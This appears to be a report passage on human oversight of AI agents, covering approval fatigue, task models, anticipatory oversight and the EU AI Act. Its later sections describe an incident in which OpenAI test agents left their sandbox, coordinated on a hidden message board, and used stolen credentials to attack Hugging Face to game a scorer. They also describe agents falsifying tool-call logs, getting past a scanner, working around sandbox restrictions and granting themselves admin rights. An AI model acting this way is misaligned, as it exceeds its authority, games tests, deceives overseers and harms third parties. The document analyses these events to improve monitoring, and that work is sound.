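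Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that better tools alone can solve this problem. They argue that current agents wear down the abilities that oversight requires.

An agent produces reasoning, tool calls, inputs, results and changes of plan faster than anyone can review them. If an invoice agent made 600 calls an hour and a clerk needed 20 seconds to check each one, the clerk would need three hours and twenty minutes to check one hour of the agent's work (the figures are invented).

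Approving calls one at a time also dulls attention. After many harmless requests, people click "approve" without reading, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. The overseer has little to do for long periods and must then expertly handle a rare emergency. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less practice its operators have when they need to take over.

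They criticize displays because agents "surface their own processing on their own terms". The overseer sees the agent's plan and tool calls in the agent's own order and vocabulary, and has to work out whether anything is wrong. SOTERIA's designers likewise built its worklist for the agent. Experienced programmers often assume that an agent will do what its plan describes.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers count approvals as successes and train on them, so that a tired overseer's approvals reward plans that are easy to skim. The next version of the agent may write plans that read more smoothly but conceal more, even though nobody intended this.

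The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues draws on studies of varying relevance. For example, a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot is weak evidence about people who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, whereas an agent acts, so someone has to follow a whole sequence of steps as it happens. This answer is convincing for approvals during a run, but reviewing a finished batch of invoices before payment is much closer to assessing a page.

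A task model can help the clerk keep pace, because a program compares the calls with the model. If 588 of the 600 calls fit, the clerk has twelve to look at. This matches the paper's proposal to automate checks for properties that need no human judgement. But a clerk who sees only the exceptions may forget what an ordinary payment looks like, as in Bainbridge's irony, and will never see a call that the program wrongly counts as fitting.

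Two other proposals in the paper would work well with a task model. One is for overseers to write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Anyone who writes the task model before reading the agent's plan has already done this. The other is to plant known errors and see whether overseers notice them. The flawed plans in He and colleagues' experiment worked much like planted errors, and most people missed them. A company could test its accounts clerk this way by adding a few simulated unapproved payments to the clerk's queue each month.

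### Rules before the run and inspection after it

If people are bad at watching agents, they could do more of their oversight before and after a run. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) make a philosophical case for this in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Their example is a research-group leader whose agent answers her mail and arranges her meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. She may as well do the work herself if she has to review every item, but if she looks only at overall results, she may learn of a problem after it has caused harm.

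They propose that she write a "normative agenda" in advance, run the agent under it, inspect what happened and revise the agenda for the next round. An agenda has four kinds of content, which a task model could hold to different degrees:

| Content | Example for the secretary agent | Place in a task model |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Keep the group's correspondence up to date | Goals at the top of the tree |
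| Limits of authority | Send unpublished manuscripts to nobody outside the group | Conditions on the step "send" |
| Considerations | Supervising students is a central duty | A written note, which no program can fully check |
| Reasons to hand over | A request fits none of the known types | A step such as "refer to supervisor" |

Live intervention remains part of the arrangement, but the agenda specifies when the agent has to stop and ask for it.

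Baum and colleagues argue that a closed list of rules can't replace the considerations, because new facts can overturn a sensible default. The agent may normally decline unexpected requests from journalists, but this is wrong if the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator of the group leader. A longer rule could cover that case, but other exceptions would follow. This objection is serious for a task model that claims to be complete, but less so for one with a "not covered" verdict, if the agent refers such cases to somebody instead of forcing them into the nearest branch.

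By inspecting traces after the run, overseers can also find faults that no single trace shows. Suppose the agent declines 30 meetings in a week, each for a good reason, and 22 of them are with students, who tend to ask at short notice. Each trace fits the task model. The group leader notices the pattern only when she looks at the whole week, and realises she never wrote down how much supervision matters to her. She can then add a condition for the next week, such as requiring the agent to ask her once it has declined three students.

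This partly answers the sceptics, because people can write or revise an agenda without keeping pace with the agent. But no experiment in the paper tests whether they do that work well. Participants in the study by He and colleagues also worked before the run, without time pressure, and they still missed most flaws and spoiled some good plans. They were correcting someone else's text for a small bonus, which may be harder than stating one's own priorities. Inspection can also become routine, and Baum and colleagues concede that a million machine-readable justifications are useless if nobody can read them.

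In their account, responsibility follows from the agenda. If the agent sends a confidential manuscript to the wrong person, the group leader has to explain why her rules and inspections seemed adequate, whether or not she was to blame. They also accept that companies should postpone using current agents for high-risk work if the agents can't follow an agenda reliably or leave records that people can inspect.

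### Whose document is it?

A task model describes the agent's work, and the overseer uses it to judge that work. The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) helps separate these two roles. Its task layer contains the job, with its goals and risks, the AI system, the people who work with the system and the organisation's procedures. The oversight layer sits above it and has its own goals, staff, tools and rules. Overseers monitor the task layer, assess risks, decide whether to act, and carry out interventions.

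The paper doesn't discuss task models, but its template for documenting oversight has places where one would fit. The goals, risks and procedures of invoice payment belong to the task layer. The program that compares the agent's calls with the model is oversight technology, and its results are among the signals that overseers monitor. The oversight layer should therefore control the approved copy of the task model, and any change that the accounts team or the agent proposes should need its approval.

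Gaube and colleagues divide oversight further into three levels, and each would use the task model differently:

- In real time, a clerk sees that a payment deviates and stops it.
- At the systemic level, a developer or manager looks at many runs together. If the agent e-mails suppliers about missing order numbers 200 times a month and the model never covers it, the model probably needs a new step.
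- At the compliance level, an officer checks whether the model includes what the law and the company's contracts require, which the traces alone can't show.

Their conditions for successful monitoring also help explain He and colleagues' result. Overseers need to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. Participants in the money task were shown the whole plan but failed to notice the flaw or interpret it correctly, so a longer display would not have helped.

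Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two overseers shared a responsibility and might each leave it to the other. These were exercises on paper, so they show that the template can expose gaps in a design but not that it prevents harm.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for selecting job applicants and for assessing people's creditworthiness, whereas an agent that only pays supplier invoices would normally fall outside the category. Three of the Act's articles matter most for the choice of a reference:

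- Article 3 defines the intended purpose of a system as the use that its provider intends, with the context and conditions of that use. The provider states it in the instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation.
- Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, and override or stop it.
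- Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to follow the instructions for use and to monitor the system's operation on that basis. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of these articles requires a machine-readable task model, but a company could turn the instructions for use into one, which would give its monitor a reference with some legal standing. Article 14 also requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a display that is adequate for one use may not be for another. Baum and colleagues suggest that, for agents, the "unexpected performance" that overseers must watch for includes patterns across many actions, like the declined meetings. A monitor that judges one run at a time would miss these patterns.

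The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

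#### An agent for any office work

The Act's approach works best when a system has a definite job. The provider of a recruitment tool can describe which applications it ranks, what data it uses and what errors it is known to make, and the deployer can monitor the tool against that description. The provider of an agent for "any office work" doesn't know whether a customer will use it to book rooms or to choose employees. The provider's instructions can explain the stop button and the permissions, but they can't describe a normal run for each customer's work.

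Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A company whose personnel department sets up a general agent to rank applicants may therefore have to define the intended purpose and design the oversight itself. Writing a task model would help with this, because the company would have to specify which data the agent may use and when a person has to decide.

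The outcome is less clear when nobody deliberately chooses to put the agent to a new use. A manager who normally uses it for correspondence can paste in 40 applications and ask for the best five. The agent has the same tools and permissions as before, and no one has registered a new purpose. If the company's monitor has task models only for approved kinds of work, it can mark the request "not covered" and hold it until someone decides whether the agent may do it.

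## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI calls the break-in the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. A test should be one of the easier kinds of work to monitor, because whoever sets it decides what the agent should do.

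*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a separate account of what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was also one of the two in the attack, and they can't rule out that it misled them. They and OpenAI set the scope of the investigation together, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected to these terms and wanted the kind of access that US accident investigators have.

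### An impossible task and a message board

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a hidden string called a flag. The instructions made clear that only the specified flaw counted. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing such work, to measure the most they could do.

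Each agent had its own isolated computer, or sandbox, with no direct internet access and was meant to have no contact with the other agents. It could fetch software packages from an internal repository.

Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and many of these are probably impossible. Agents stuck on the unsolved tasks began looking for other ways to pass. On 8 July some of them found that they could leave messages for each other in the package repository. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the main message board over the next five days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

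About 700 agents took part in the attack itself, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. They used login credentials that third parties had left exposed online, ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems, took more credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

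The agents had already worked out their flags without using the specified flaw, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, about 60% had this main motive, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other runs. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two motives overlap, and the investigators had little time to check their classification. OpenAI used no scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

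Many of the agents recognized in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. One acknowledged this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### Alerts that did not stop the tests

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own timeline supports this:

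| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to the package repository, the first known case |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note there asking others for a missing file |
| About 26 May | An internal team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run with a message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
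| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator rights in the repository |
| 7 July | Tests resume with a rebuilt repository |
| 19 July | An alert about other activity starts the investigation that links OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face |

On 27 June the responders knew that agents were using the repository for something it wasn't meant for, but they had no agreed response. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders also did not grasp the significance of the messages in early July. It now plans to define which kinds of behaviour require escalation. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June that default would have mattered more than a better monitor, because the responders already knew about the misuse.

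### Steps, limits and outcomes compared

Neither report compares different references for judging the agents. The following analysis applies three invented ones to the reported events. A tree of expected steps for an ExploitGym task might be:

```
0  Exploit the specified flaw and submit the flag
│     order: 1, then 2 and 3 as often as needed, then 4
├── 1  Read the task and the program's code
├── 2  Build and test an exploit in the sandbox
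│        (may install packages from the repository)
├── 3  Run the exploit against the target
└── 4  Submit the flag     requires: 3 has succeeded
```

A list of limits in Vicente's sense might be:

- **Systems:** the agent's own sandbox, its assigned target, and downloads from the package repository.
- **Accounts:** only the credentials that came with the task.
- **Communication:** none with other agents or with anyone outside the test.

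The third reference is a statement of the wanted outcome, which here is simply the correct flag. The verdicts would be:

| What an agent does | Steps | Limits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs a package | Fits | Within limits | No verdict |
| Leaves a message for other agents | Not covered | Breaks a limit | No verdict |
| Uses a stranger's Hugging Face login | Not covered | Breaks a limit | No verdict |
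| Runs commands on Hugging Face's servers | Not covered | Breaks a limit | No verdict |
| Submits a flag it worked out some other way | Deviates | Within limits | Fits |
| Crashes its own target as an experiment for the others | Not covered | Within limits | Flag missing |
| Finds the task impossible and stops | Not covered | Within limits | Flag missing |

The list of limits does best on the events that made this an incident. Writing to the repository breaks the first limit, so a monitor using the list would have flagged a violation on 20 April, nearly twelve weeks before the attack. But OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials that let them write there, and they built the first message board without exploiting any vulnerability. The limit existed only in the designers' intentions. Writing the limits down would have given someone a reason to check them against the agents' permissions.

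Separate limits on the systems an agent may contact and the accounts it may use are worth the effort. In a training run on 13 May, an agent was allowed to use the internet, so its search of Hugging Face's website for a missing file was acceptable. It then used somebody else's exposed login. A monitor that checked only which systems the agent contacted would not have flagged either action.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes the incident as a series of crossed limits: unauthorised communication, misuse of shared infrastructure, internet access and access to other companies' systems. Describing it as a series of missing steps would make little sense, because nobody can write down the proper steps for discovering an exploit.

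#### Where the limits give no verdict

An agent that obtains the flag by other means can stay within all three limits. The tree detects this if its last condition is checkable, but the outcome reference counts it as a success. A similar problem arose in one of OpenAI's training runs, where an agent had to publish a post with a particular time, but the page had no function for setting it. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time. Because the post met the requirement, the agent received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later.

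Some agents agreed to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances so that the others could learn from the results, and one of these experiments crashed its agent's target. An agent is allowed to test its own target, and a test may crash it. Only the earlier messages show that this crash was meant to help the other agents, so a monitor that judged each agent separately would probably mistake it for an accident.

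All three references also depend on an accurate trace, but accounts of the traces' accuracy are hard to reconcile. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the record of some tool calls, mostly in small tests. OpenAI says none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Perhaps the monitors use different logs from the ones the investigators received. If they use the same logs, a conformance check could return "fits" for a command the agent never ran.

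#### Harmless actions that would raise an alarm

Neither report gives the number of harmless actions, so nobody can calculate false-alarm rates for the three references from the published facts, but invented figures can show roughly how they compare. Suppose 20,000 agents make 1,000 tool calls each, and one call in ten is a reasonable experiment that the analyst didn't foresee. The tree then returns "not covered" two million times. Adding a broad node for "any experiment in the sandbox" would remove nearly all of these, but the tree would then do little more than forbid actions outside the sandbox, as a list of limits does.

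The limits would set off fewer false alarms than the outcome reference. If one in a hundred of the 20,000 agents breaks a limit innocently, for example because an installation script tries to contact a public website, the overseers get 200 alerts. The outcome reference raises no alerts while the agents are working, but at the end it reports a missing flag for every honest attempt at an unsolved task. If the runs were spread evenly over ExploitGym, that would be about 4,400 reports.

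This comparison makes limits look easier to enforce than they usually are in an office, because an agent in a security test needs almost nothing outside its sandbox. The agent that investigates supplier costs has to read company files, search the internet and write to people. If its limits forbade all contact with outsiders, it couldn't ask a supplier about a price. If they allowed contact "where necessary", somebody would have to judge each message.

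### A monitor for the whole sequence

On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the attack, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a post about a different problem with long-running models. It describes the limited internal use of a model that could work by itself for very long periods. This model often kept trying when it met a barrier, whereas earlier models usually stopped, and OpenAI paused access to it.

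In one case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it, the model took a series of steps to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself, but together they led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI concludes that a monitor should check what outcome a sequence of actions would lead to, as well as whether each action is allowed.

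OpenAI's monitor reviews the whole run as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing "a user constraint or safety boundary". It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. So its reference consists mainly of limits set by the user and OpenAI, and has no tree of expected steps. According to AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, an earlier OpenAI monitor also compared an agent's actions with the user's intent and the company's security and compliance rules.

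A user's intention is a much less definite reference than a list of systems. The monitor has to infer it from the conversation, and a model that judges what a run is "working towards" partly sets the standard it applies. This lets it catch combinations of actions that no rule mentions, but also makes its verdict harder to check, because an overseer who disagrees has no written rule to cite.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low in severity. One of these was a command that would have killed every process the model was permitted to kill if it had not timed out. The post gives no detection or false-alarm rate. According to the post, the first version was deliberately conservative and OpenAI has since reduced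 unnecessary interruptions, which matters because people who see too many harmless alerts stop reading them.

These safeguards covered the internal use of that model. OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on internal coding and covered research runs such as the ExploitGym tests much less. OpenAI now claims that its current monitor, which reads the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents wrote very openly about their plans. But OpenAI refined its detection after studying this incident, so the monitor may do worse on a new attack. A simple rule against messages between agents would have raised the alarm on 8 July, more than two days before the breach, without interpreting the agents' reasoning.

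### An agreed scope of autonomy

OpenAI also has a written standard for how its models should behave, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which includes a passage on acting within an agreed scope of autonomy. As a reference for monitoring, such a scope consists of limits and the subgoals the agent may pursue. It resembles the upper part of a task model but does not give the order of the steps.

Unlike a list of limits, the permitted subgoals could have let a monitor flag agents when they began trying to find out how the scorer worked, even before they had touched another company's systems. For an ExploitGym task, the permitted subgoals might be to study the program, to build an exploit for the specified flaw, and to report that the task seems impossible. None of these covers investigating the scorer. The monitor would have needed the agents' written reasoning, and it would probably also have flagged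 many agents that briefly wondered about the scoring and then continued with the task.

Permission to report an impossible task may be just as useful. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. Some saw no way to do it, and one noted that there was no user to notify. In the Model Spec, OpenAI recommends that a model ask clarifying questions where appropriate, but that only helps if someone can answer. The supermarket cashiers in Annett's example, by contrast, had "Refer to supervisor" among their tasks.

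An agreed scope also has to settle which document applies when two conflict. In one incident in the July post, OpenAI told its long-running model to post the results of a public benchmark only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark's own instructions told participants to submit results on the public site GitHub. The model followed the benchmark and spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its sandbox. A task model based on the benchmark's instructions would allow the submission. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a "chain of command" determines which instructions apply. A monitor's reference would need to include the result, which here is "Slack only".

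Some evidence suggests that written bounds influence an agent's behaviour. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tests with the software and standing instructions that its coding customers get, which encourage the model to stay within bounds. The model's tendency to break into outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The software and the instructions changed together, so it is unclear how much the wording contributed. A hundredfold reduction also may not be enough when so many agents run at once. It would still leave seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found the credentials that made the Hugging Face break-in possible.

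An agent also has to remember its bounds for the whole run. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. The company paused internal access to the long-running model and restored limited access only after it had made such changes and tested the new monitor. In June, on-call staff had also seen the ExploitGym agents act outside their intended bounds, but they let the run continue.
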